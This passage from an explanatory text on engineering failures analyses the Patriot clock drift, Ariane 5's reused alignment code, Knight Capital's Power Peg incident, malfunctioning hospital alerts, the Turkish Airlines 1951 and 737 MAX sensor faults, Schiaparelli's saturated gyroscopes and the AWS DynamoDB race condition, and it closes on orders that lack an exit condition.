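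On 21 February, the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message gave no specific run time because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for tracking to fail. A crew that knew the 20-hour limit could have restarted the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport.

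The Army also had little data of its own on how the batteries performed. Patriots had no built-in recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach external ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and the recorded data revealed the shift.

Even with a correct clock, the battery might not have saved the soldiers. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported that two principal documents did not support the Patriot project manager's claim of success against 70 per cent of Iraqi Scuds. The clock error kept the battery from engaging this Scud, but the evidence does not show how likely an engagement was to succeed.

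### Reuse: Ariane 5 flight 501

The Patriot failed partly because programmers changed old software incompletely. The European rocket Ariane 5 failed because engineers kept old software that the rocket did not need. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it veered off course about 37 seconds after the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, broke up and exploded.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the loss of the rocket to its inertial reference system, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure orientation and movement. Before launch, the system aligns itself by finding which way is down and which way is north. The alignment calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known position. Once the rocket moves, the calculation treats real movement as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

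The calculation nevertheless ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because of a requirement that engineers had written more than ten years earlier for previous Ariane models. On Ariane 4, the unit switched into flight mode nine seconds before the planned launch. Five seconds before launch, the rocket started other operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, they might still launch the same day, but redoing the normal alignment took 45 minutes or more and could make them miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore kept the alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, so that the ground equipment had time to take back control. Controllers used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

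Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software. The Board presumed that engineers thought it unwise to make unnecessary changes to software that worked well on Ariane 4.

The alignment calculation produced a number called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity the unit sensed. The software converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can represent very large values, into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. In the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, the horizontal bias could not go beyond this range. But horizontal velocity built up five times faster on Ariane 5, and the number became too large to convert.

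The programmers had found seven variables whose conversion might fail and had protected four of them. Protecting the other three would have used more of the computer's capacity, and the project aimed to use no more than 80 per cent of it. The partners reasoned that the values of these three, which included the horizontal bias, were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no direct reference to this reasoning in the source code. It also found that nobody had fully analysed what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off, so the assumption held on Ariane 4 partly by luck.

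The failed conversion raised an exception, a signal that the software has met a condition it cannot handle normally. The specification required the unit to report a failure and shut down its processor after any exception. This made sense for a random hardware fault, because the rocket carried a second unit that could take over. But the second unit had identical hardware and software and was measuring the same flight, so it had shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds before the active unit failed.

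A backup protects against faults that are unlikely to hit both units at once, but a design error they share will hit both whenever they both meet the condition that triggers it. The Warsaw airliner's spoilers had a similar weakness. Either of two conditions could have released them, but one weather front prevented both.

After shutting down, the active unit sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated them as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

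The Board recommended switching off the alignment calculation immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running no software in flight unless the flight needs it. It also asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in the code about the values that equipment would provide. Leaving working software alone can still be sensible, because if Skeel is right about the Patriot, careless changes to old code can be just as dangerous as reusing it unchanged. But Ariane's engineers reused the code on a new trajectory, and it had been safe partly because of the old one.

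### Reuse: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its order-routing software sent millions of unintended orders to the market in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

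Knight's router filled each customer order, called a parent order, by sending one or more smaller child orders to trading venues. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, another piece of code counted the shares traded and stopped it once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's software. Because Knight no longer used Power Peg, nobody tested whether it would still stop.

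In July 2012, Knight prepared its router for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had switched Power Peg on. The change depended on every server having the new code. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

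When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter and so kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but did not pass this information to the router. From 212 parent orders, Knight made about four million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 per order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of short positions, which are sales of stock it did not own.

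From about 8:01 that morning, some orders for trading before the market opened triggered automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, the system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

Knight's first attempts at repair made matters worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a faulty release, but it is safe only if that version can handle the orders now coming in. These orders still carried the flag, so they started Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

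Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in another incident ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to generate prices on Monday morning. Knight responded by restricting that system's hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these fixes as too narrow because Knight had not considered whether it could stop erroneous orders whatever their cause.

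This criticism supports Dekker and Woods's argument against treating each failure as a separate problem. Knight could have had the router compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, or linked its trading to an automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Neither control would have required anyone to remember Power Peg. Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The SEC (2013) announced in a press release that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges.

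### Changed surroundings: hospital alerts

Hospitals use clinical decision support, software that checks a patient's electronic record against rules and prompts staff, for example by suggesting a blood test. The rules depend on drug codes, lists and services that other people maintain, and on medical guidance that can go out of date while the software stays the same.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in a record system that the hospital had built and had recently stopped using. They found the first by chance and the others by examining records of how often alerts appeared. To estimate the size of each malfunction, they fitted a linear model to periods when the alert was working normally, allowing for gradual growth and quieter weekends. They then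 compared its predictions with the number of alerts that had appeared.

| Alert | What changed | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
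| Many alerts across the system | A software upgrade | About three days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Antiplatelet drugs for coronary artery disease | An outside drug-classification service developed a fault | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, can disturb the thyroid gland. The hospital's rule suggested a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by the code 40. In November 2009, the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

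The alert failed gradually. Patients already on the drug kept code 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had code 7099, but they were not due an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so the change had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them. Over the whole period, the alert appeared 23,519 times against a predicted 33,293. One of the researchers discovered the problem in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear for several test patients during a demonstration of the system. The team corrected it the next day.

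The rule worked as written even for the patients it missed. A record with code 7099 never met the rule's condition, so it satisfied the rule vacuously.

Wright and colleagues then drew graphs for all 201 active alerts and looked for odd patterns. The lead-test alert had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. The hospital's manual log showed no change to the rule since 2006, so the researchers restored old backup tapes. They found that somebody had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status without specifying any values. The system always treated these blank conditions as false, so the alert could never appear. This rule failed because somebody had changed it, whereas the amiodarone rule had stayed the same while its surroundings changed.

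The errors from the upgrade were far more obvious. Programmers had tidied the code that processed reminders without intending to change what it did. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy then showed repeated suggestions for mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Many users reported the problem immediately.

Users also quickly reported problems with the antiplatelet alert, which recommends drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease who are not already taking one. The rule relied on an outside service to identify antiplatelet drugs. After somebody restarted the service's server, a database fault made it classify no drugs as antiplatelets. Every patient with the disease then appeared untreated, and the rule could not detect that the list of antiplatelets was empty. Even with the early reports, staff took several weeks to find the cause.

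The two malfunctions that removed alerts lasted for years, while the two that added alerts lasted for days or weeks. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but a plausible explanation is that an unwanted alert interrupts somebody who can complain, while a missing one gives a doctor nothing to notice. The figures overstate how many patients the malfunctions affected, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

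To see whether other hospitals had similar problems, Wright and colleagues emailed a survey to a professional association of medical information officers and received 29 replies. Of these, 27 (93 per cent) reported at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds of respondents had them at least once a year. Eighteen had seen malfunctions when they upgraded their record software, and 18 when data codes or fields changed. The sample was small and, as the researchers acknowledged, unrepresentative. Officers who had dealt with a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so the survey does not establish a rate for American hospitals.

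Later studies suggest that problems like those in Boston's home-made system also occur elsewhere. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including trouble with code updates, software upgrades and moving rules between computing environments. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) described nine cases involving the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts and others missed true ones. A common cause was that a rule's list of routes included some that do not carry a drug through the whole body. A skin cream, for example, might then set off a warning meant for tablets.

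A more recent case from the Mayo Clinic involved no change to the software. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff between January and June 2023. They looked at how often staff overrode each alert and how the numbers changed over time. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and the numbers for three of these had risen sharply.

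One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. It surged in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring masks against COVID-19 except around high-risk patients, and came to account for almost 10 per cent of overrides. A technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the live system during the study period.

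The timing makes the new masking policy a likely cause, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy applied across the organisation and one location produced most of the overrides. Bedside nurses there thought checking isolation precautions was outside their job, and many were new to the role. The site's patients and infection rules were also more complex than elsewhere. The alert was originally for infection-control administrators, but the clinic later changed it to also interrupt nurses and other staff. That decision may have caused little trouble until the masking policy changed.

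The Mayo team ranked alerts by how often they appeared and how often staff overrode them, so its method would also have missed a rule that had stopped firing before January 2023, as the amiodarone rule in Boston had begun to do.

### What testing could have caught

A test might have exposed most of these problems before they did harm, but the tests needed different kinds of knowledge.

| Case | A check that could have exposed the problem | What the tester needed to know |
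|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Run a battery for a day and measure the range gate | Crews might leave batteries on for that long |
| Ariane 5 | Feed the inertial unit simulated data from an Ariane 5 flight | The planned trajectory |
| Knight Capital | Compare the software on all eight servers | Which servers should have the new code |
| Amiodarone alert | Try the rule on a patient whose record has the new code | The code had changed |
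| Isolation alert | Ask which alerts depend on the masking policy | The policy was about to change |

Ariane 5 offered the best opportunity to find the fault by testing. The inertial unit had passed rigorous tests as a piece of equipment, but the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of its specification, so nobody tested it on that trajectory. Engineers could have run that test on the ground, using simulated accelerometer signals and a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. The testers would not have needed to know about the horizontal bias beforehand.

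The project had another chance to find the error in its simulations of complete flights. Engineers had first planned to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models. They argued that the units would already be fully qualified and that the test electronics could not match the units' precision. The Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought a less precise test of the real units would have been more useful. It also acknowledged that reviewers on such a programme deal with thousands of potential failures, and that errors of this type are not easy to find.

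A test based on the Patriot's original design would have used runs of a few hours and found only a small shift. A longer test would have revealed the problem, but the Army would have had to doubt that crews switched their batteries off before it thought to run one. The Israeli data gave it a reason to doubt this. The Army did run an endurance test, but GAO mentions it only among the measures taken after the attack.

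The new code at Knight worked on all seven servers that had it, so testing it would probably have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the installation, which missed one server. The SEC concluded that a simple second check could have revealed this and prevented the losses. It also noted that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have shown that it no longer stopped. By then Power Peg had been out of use for two years, and deleting it would have been more dependable than retesting it.

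Hospitals can use regression tests, which rerun old tests after a change to check that everything else still works. The Boston hospital had no such process when somebody altered the lead-test rule, and even a simple one would probably have caught the blank conditions. But a regression test might have missed the fault in the amiodarone rule. If the stored test patient had been on the drug since before November 2009, the record would have contained code 40, the same outdated code that the rule relied on. The alert would have appeared, and the test would have passed every time.

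No test of the software alone would have predicted the surge in isolation alerts, because the software did not change. To predict it, somebody had to connect a decision about masks with an alert about isolation. A panel of more than thirty specialists who oversaw the clinic's decision support was unfamiliar with the alert when the researchers showed it to them. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommend that every alert keep an operational owner after it goes into use.

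## Acting on an outdated picture of the world

The amiodarone alert went wrong over years and the Patriot battery over hours. A controller's process model can also become outdated within a second, even in a situation the designers expected and wrote a suitable rule for.

Suppose the laboratory's site controller counts the people inside so that it never locks anybody in. A dead door sensor may report that nobody has passed, just as a working one would on a quiet day. If the controller adds one for each entry and subtracts one for each exit, a visitor who slips in behind a colleague makes the count wrong for the rest of the day, even if the sensor makes no further mistakes. Or the controller may read a correct count of zero, start locking twenty doors in turn, and lock the last one just after somebody has walked in through it. The count is then stale state, meaning stored information that was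 correct when the controller read it but is wrong by the time the controller acts on it.

### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traced the accident to a false height reading, which led the autothrottle, the system that controls engine thrust, to reduce thrust as if the aircraft were touching down.

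A 737 has two radio altimeters, which measure height by timing a radio signal to the ground and back. The autothrottle takes its height from the left one and switches to the right one only if the left one marks its data as unusable. On Flight 1951, the left altimeter began giving wrong readings shortly after take-off. During the approach, it gave a height of −8 feet and marked it as valid. The investigators found no single cause for the wrong readings. The manufacturer suggested that the signal might have gone straight from the transmitting antenna to the receiving antenna, without reaching the ground. Such a signal arrives almost at once, so the calculated height is close to zero.

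A height near zero is normal during landing. Just before a 737 touches down, its nose rises (the flare) and the autothrottle reduces thrust to idle. The autothrottle enters this mode, called "retard flare", when four conditions are met.

| Condition | What it normally indicates | What met it on Flight 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| Radio height below 27 feet | The wheels are about to touch the runway | The false reading of −8 feet |
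| Flaps beyond 12.5 degrees | The crew has prepared the wings for landing | The crew had set the flaps to position 15 |
| Autothrottle in a speed mode | The autothrottle is holding a chosen speed | The crew had selected a speed |
| Aircraft neither holding a selected altitude nor moving towards one | The aircraft is on its final descent | The crew had just started a descent towards the glide path |

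The false height did not affect thrust while the autopilot held the aircraft at 2,000 feet. About 100 seconds before the crash, the crew selected a descent, and all four conditions became true. The thrust levers moved to idle, and the word "RETARD" appeared on the pilots' displays.

At first the aircraft behaved much as the crew would have expected. Air traffic controllers had turned it towards the runway so late that it was above the glide path, the sloping line that aircraft follow to land. It needed to slow down and lose height, and idle thrust helps with both.

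The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right-hand altimeter, which gave the correct height. As the speed fell, the autopilot raised the nose to keep enough lift to stay on the glide path. One automatic system had begun to land the aircraft while the autopilot was still flying the approach, and each was following its rules for the height it received.

The crew had selected a speed of 144 knots. The aircraft slowed below this at about 750 feet, and 24 seconds later, at 460 feet and 107 knots, the control columns shook to warn of an approaching stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over the controls, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected the autothrottle three seconds after the warning began. The levers went fully forward six seconds later, but by then the aircraft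 had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

The pilots had noticed the faulty altimeter. Landing gear warnings had sounded from above 8,000 feet, while the captain's display showed −8 feet, and the captain and the pilot in the observer's seat mentioned the radio altimeter. But their manuals did not explain what a faulty left altimeter could do to the autothrottle. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009) treated the accident as an "automation surprise" and discussed the pilots' training in terms of "buggy mental models". The Dutch Safety Board also criticised the crew for not monitoring their speed and for continuing below 1,000 feet with the landing checklist unfinished, when airline rules required them to break off the approach.

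Five years earlier, in 2004, Boeing's safety review board had discussed two similar cases, in which a negative height reading had put the autothrottle into landing mode at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that there was no safety problem. As far as the investigators could determine, Boeing reasoned that such an event was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots would have enough warning to intervene. The rule's safety therefore depended on assumptions about both pilots and altimeters.

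Boeing received little of the information that might have led it to reconsider. Data from the accident aircraft showed 148 false height readings in 1,143 flights over ten months, but pilots had reported only a few of them. On two of the aircraft's earlier flights, the autothrottle had gone into landing mode in the air. Neither crew recorded this in the technical log, because either the fault did not return on the flight home or nobody could reproduce it on the ground. Boeing estimated that in 2008, aircraft of this 737 generation had 456 false height readings without a failure warning. It received two reports that year of the landing mode starting as a result.

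### The 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents, Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019, also began with a false reading from one sensor. Boeing had added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to lower the nose if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, became too high. On both flights a sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down even though the aircraft's attitude was normal.

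MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor, so it could not detect that the reading was wrong. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, faster than pilots could with their electric switches. It could stop after 10 seconds and start again five seconds later, for as long as the reading stayed in its trigger range. A single false activation might have caused only a brief scare, but repeated ones could keep steepening the dive.

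Boeing left MCAS out of the new model's safety case, the documented argument that an aircraft is safe. When one of its engineers asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the software, test pilots dismissed the concern. The manuals did not describe MCAS by name, and the Lion Air pilots did not know it existed. Leaving it out of the manuals made sense only if a crew could deal with a malfunction without knowing its cause. Boeing had made a similar assumption in 2004, when it judged that pilots would notice a landing mode that had engaged by mistake and take over.

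After the first accident, pilots received a procedure for recovering control by turning the stabiliser with a hand wheel. The procedure assumed that they would be strong enough to turn it. The Ethiopian aircraft was diving so fast that the force of the air on its tail made the wheel too hard to turn effectively. The crew's remaining option was to turn the electric trim back on, but this also reactivated MCAS. The sensor reading was still false, so the software pushed the nose down again.

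Boeing has maintained that the crews had a way to recover. However, an alert meant to show when the 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet, so most crews lacked a useful piece of evidence.

### Schiaparelli

On the 737s, the false readings continued throughout the emergency. The European Space Agency (ESA) lander Schiaparelli crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 because of a measurement problem that had ended almost two minutes earlier. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) sets out the findings of the inquiry board that Tolker-Nielsen chaired.

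Schiaparelli carried gyroscopes that measured how fast it was turning. Its software added up these measurements to estimate which way the lander was pointing. For rotation about one axis, the calculation is

$$\hat{\theta}(t) = \hat{\theta}(t_0) + \int_{t_0}^{t} \omega_m(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the estimated angle, $\omega_m$ is the measured turning rate and $t_0$ is the time of the last known angle. An error in the measured rate at any moment stays in the total, even if every later measurement is perfect. Ships that navigate by adding up their movements from a known position have the same weakness, which contributed to the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995.

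Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and swung the lander back and forth roughly two and a half times a second. The lander briefly turned faster than its gyroscopes could measure, so the measuring unit raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the software used the gyroscopes' limit as the turning rate. The real swings largely cancelled out, but the software calculated a steady turn in one direction.

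The main contractor believed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds. It lasted about a second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, and the estimated angle ended up about 165 degrees wrong. If the error built up steadily over that second, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of only about 2.5 degrees. This fits the inquiry board's view that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds.

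The wrong angle did no harm until the lander switched on its radar, which measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis. To turn this distance $r$ into an altitude $h$, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated angle from the vertical:

$$h = r\cos\hat{\theta}$$

The lander was hanging almost upright, so its true altitude was close to $r$. But the cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so when $r$ is 3.7 kilometres, the formula gives an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres, which is below the surface of Mars.

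| Time (UTC) | What happened to the lander | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute opened and the lander began to swing | Built up an error of about 165 degrees |
| 14:46:03 | The lander dropped its front heat shield | Kept the wrong angle |
| 14:46:19 | The radar came on and gave sound measurements | Used the wrong angle to calculate a negative altitude |
| 14:46:46 | The lander was still descending under its parachute | Accepted the radar data after a consistency check had failed for more than five seconds |
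| 14:46:49 | The parachute and rear shell came away | Had found the altitude low enough to release them |
| 14:46:51 | The braking thrusters started | Began the powered descent |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stopped at an altitude of about 3.7 kilometres | Had found the lander's energy low enough to stop them |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hit the surface at about 150 metres per second | Had already switched to surface operations |

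The rule for stopping the thrusters combined altitude and vertical speed into a measure of energy. Per kilogram of lander, this is

$$E = gh + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity, about 3.7 metres per second squared on Mars, and $v$ is the vertical speed. At an altitude near zero and a low speed, $E$ is small, so the thrusters can stop. An altitude of −3.6 kilometres makes the first term about −13,000 joules per kilogram. The lander would have needed a speed of more than 160 metres per second just to bring the total up to zero. The thrusters therefore stopped as soon as their control logic allowed, after three seconds instead of the planned 30, as ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports.

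Before the software released the parachute, its consistency check had correctly found that the radar data disagreed with the measuring unit's estimates. But the designers had considered only radar faults as a cause of disagreement. They knew that the lander could not land without radar, so they had programmed the software to use the radar data anyway after a time limit. The radar data were correct, but the software combined them with the wrong angle.

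Thomas's slides on Leveson's approach to safety, *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction*, present Schiaparelli as an accident without a component failure. The inquiry largely supports this, since it found no fault in the measuring unit and concluded that the software had performed as expected. But when the project accepted the unit, nobody had measured how long its saturation flag lasted, and the contractor was wrong about how the unit worked.

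### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, businesses and services in several countries that relied on a data-centre region in northern Virginia began to lose access to DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes act in a particular order.

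The fault was in the software that managed DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts the name of a service into the numerical addresses of its computers. DynamoDB's entries change often as AWS adds capacity or removes faulty machines, so AWS had automated the updates.

A program called the Planner monitored the load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic. It regularly produced a new plan listing the load balancers for each endpoint, the name that customers connect to. Programs called Enactors then put these plans into DNS. AWS ran three Enactors independently in separate zones so that updates could continue if one failed.

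Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the endpoints, which usually took little time. On 19 October, one Enactor had to retry several endpoints and fell far behind. The timeline shows what followed, using invented plan numbers.

| Time (Pacific) | Event | Plan at the main endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Before 11:48 pm | The slow Enactor checks that plan 101 is newer than plan 100 and starts work | 100 |
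| Before 11:48 pm | Retries delay it while the Planner produces plans 102 to 140 | 100 |
| Before 11:48 pm | Another Enactor applies plan 140 to every endpoint and starts a clean-up of much older plans | 140 |
| About 11:48 pm | The slow Enactor reaches the main endpoint and replaces plan 140 with plan 101 | 101 |
| 11:48 pm | The clean-up deletes plan 101, which removes every address for the endpoint | None |
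| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS records as the source of the outage | None |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records | A working plan |

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the Enactor wrote the plan. The clean-up relied on a different assumption, that no endpoint would still be using a plan many generations old, which was true until the slow Enactor put such a plan back into use. Neither mistake alone would have emptied the directory entry. The old plan would have left the endpoint with outdated addresses, and the clean-up would have deleted only unneeded plans.

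The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 am, but related problems lasted until 2:20 pm. For example, a server could start new virtual machines for customers only if it held a lease, a permission that expires unless another program renews it. Many leases had expired during the outage, and the program that renewed them could not keep up with the backlog.

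A check like this can work for years because the gap between checking and writing is usually short. Suppose other Enactors apply newer plans at random moments, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per minute. The chance that a check is still valid after $T$ minutes is then

$$P = e^{-\lambda T}$$

At one new plan a minute, the check is still valid 98 per cent of the time after one second, but less than 1 per cent of the time after five minutes. AWS has not published the real intervals, but the formula shows why the check would probably pass a test under normal conditions and could become almost useless after a long delay.

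Little in the service's record suggested an outage was coming. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes a consultant's figure of 99.84 per cent availability for the year to 25 October 2025. That is about 14 hours of downtime, roughly the length of the October outage, so the service must have had almost no other downtime that year.

AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before restarting them, but it did not describe the fix. A standard remedy is to give every plan a version number and check it again at the moment of writing. A plan with version $v$ may replace the live plan only if

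$$v > v_{\text{live}}$$

The comparison and the write have to happen in one indivisible step. If an Enactor compares the versions and then writes separately, another Enactor can still write in between, although it has less time to do so. AWS already updated each endpoint indivisibly, but the Enactor checked that its plan was newer before the update began. If the update had included the comparison, DNS would have rejected plan 101 because plan 140 was live.

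Similarly, the clean-up should delete a plan only if no endpoint is using it at that moment. Version numbers also rely on the assumption that the newest plan is the best one. If the latest plan is faulty and engineers want to return to an older one, they have to reissue it under a new number. Language-model agents can also act on outdated information when they edit a file based on a copy they read many steps earlier.

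### Second sensors, plausibility checks and fresh readings

Rereading the current value would have prevented the AWS outage because DNS held the correct version number all along. It would not have helped on the 737s, because the new sensor readings their software received throughout the flight were also false. On the 737 MAX, fresh readings from the faulty sensor made MCAS start again. Schiaparelli's gyroscopes soon recovered, but accurate new turning rates could not remove the old error from the estimated angle. The lander needed a separate measurement of which way was down. The inquiry board thought the radar could have supplied most of this information.

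A second sensor could have helped on both 737 models. From 2006, some new 737s had autothrottle software that allowed the landing mode only if the readings from the two radio altimeters were within 20 feet of each other. On Flight 1951, the readings differed by about 2,000 feet when the mode started. But the aircraft, like about 1,200 others, had an autothrottle from another manufacturer that could not use this software.

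A system can detect that two readings disagree without being able to tell which one is wrong, so designers also have to choose a safe response. The autothrottle could keep holding the selected speed, and MCAS could stay off and alert the pilots. Schiaparelli had no equally simple option because it was falling towards Mars and had to land with whatever information it had.

The comparison also depends on the two altimeters not going wrong together. The manufacturer thought that snow, ice and corrosion may have contributed to the altimeter fault. Because a 737's four altimeter antennas sit in a line under the fuselage, bad weather could affect both altimeters. If both read about −8 feet, they would agree, and the comparison would allow the landing mode. The Dutch Safety Board found in tests that the new software could not always prevent an unwanted landing mode.

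Ariane 5's two inertial units shared a design error, and Schiaparelli's landing simulations similarly shared a flaw in their parachute model. Before the flight, engineers simulated the landing many times under randomly varied conditions. Every run used a model that left out rapid changes in the area of the open canopy, so more runs would have repeated the omission. The inquiry board found that these changes could explain the violent swinging. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the landing with a more detailed model, the gyroscopes reached their limit in a substantial number of cases.

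Plausibility checks compare a value with what is physically possible. Tolker-Nielsen recommended several for later landers, including one that would reject a negative altitude and another that would reject a jump from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. Schiaparelli's software could also have used the radar echoes as evidence that the lander was not upside down, because an upside-down lander's radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echoes from the ground.

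The false height on Flight 1951 would have been harder to reject. A radio altimeter can correctly read close to zero on a runway, so a simple limit on its range might have accepted −8 feet. A better check would compare the radio height with the altitude from air pressure. Schiphol lies 11 feet below sea level in flat country, so an aircraft at 2,000 feet could not have been on the ground there. Near mountains, however, the two heights can differ by thousands of feet even when both are correct, so the check would also need a map of the terrain.

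A plausibility check can also reject a true value that its designers thought impossible. Schiaparelli really did swing violently under its parachute, although the engineers had not expected it. If they had programmed the software to dismiss such high turning rates as sensor faults, it would have discarded evidence of that motion. The response to a failed check matters as much here as it did when the lander's software accepted the radar data.

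Repeated health checks made the later stages of the AWS outage worse. AWS's load balancers automatically checked machines and removed faulty ones from service. On the morning of 20 October, new machines came into service before their network settings had fully reached them, so some checks failed even though the machines were healthy. The system removed these machines, put them back when the next check succeeded, and then removed them again. This work slowed the checking system, which then took even more capacity out of service. At 9:36 am, engineers turned off the automatic removals across zones, and the healthy machines came back into use.

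## Orders without an end condition

At AWS, the automatic removals stopped only when engineers switched them off. Other procedures can continue for weeks or years after they are no longer needed, because their designers thought more about starting them than ending them.

### Starting and stopping

An entry condition is the test that starts a procedure, and an exit condition is the test that ends it. A porch light needs only one test, since it comes on when it is dark and goes off when it is not. A medical quarantine needs a separate exit condition because its entry condition, possible exposure to a disease, is a past event. If a quarantine lasted as long as its entry condition was true, a traveller who sat beside an infected passenger on 1 March would be confined for life, because they will always have sat there. The quarantine instead ends when it is clear whether the traveller has the disease.

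Engineers handle this with a latched state, one that stays on after its trigger has gone and ends only when something resets it. If $q_t$ says whether the order is in force at step $t$, then

$$q_{t+1} = \text{entry}_t \lor (q_t \land \lnot\,\text{exit}_t)$$

The order is in force at the next step if the entry condition is true now, or if the order is already in force and the exit condition is false. If the exit condition can never become true, the order stays in force forever once the entry condition has been true.

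Latching is often the right choice. A heater that switches on and off at exactly 19 degrees may do so every few seconds, so a designer might set it to start at 18 and stop at 20. Between those temperatures, it stays on or off, whichever it was. But a latch needs a working exit, and each kind of exit relies on a different assumption.

| What ends the order | Example | What has to be true |
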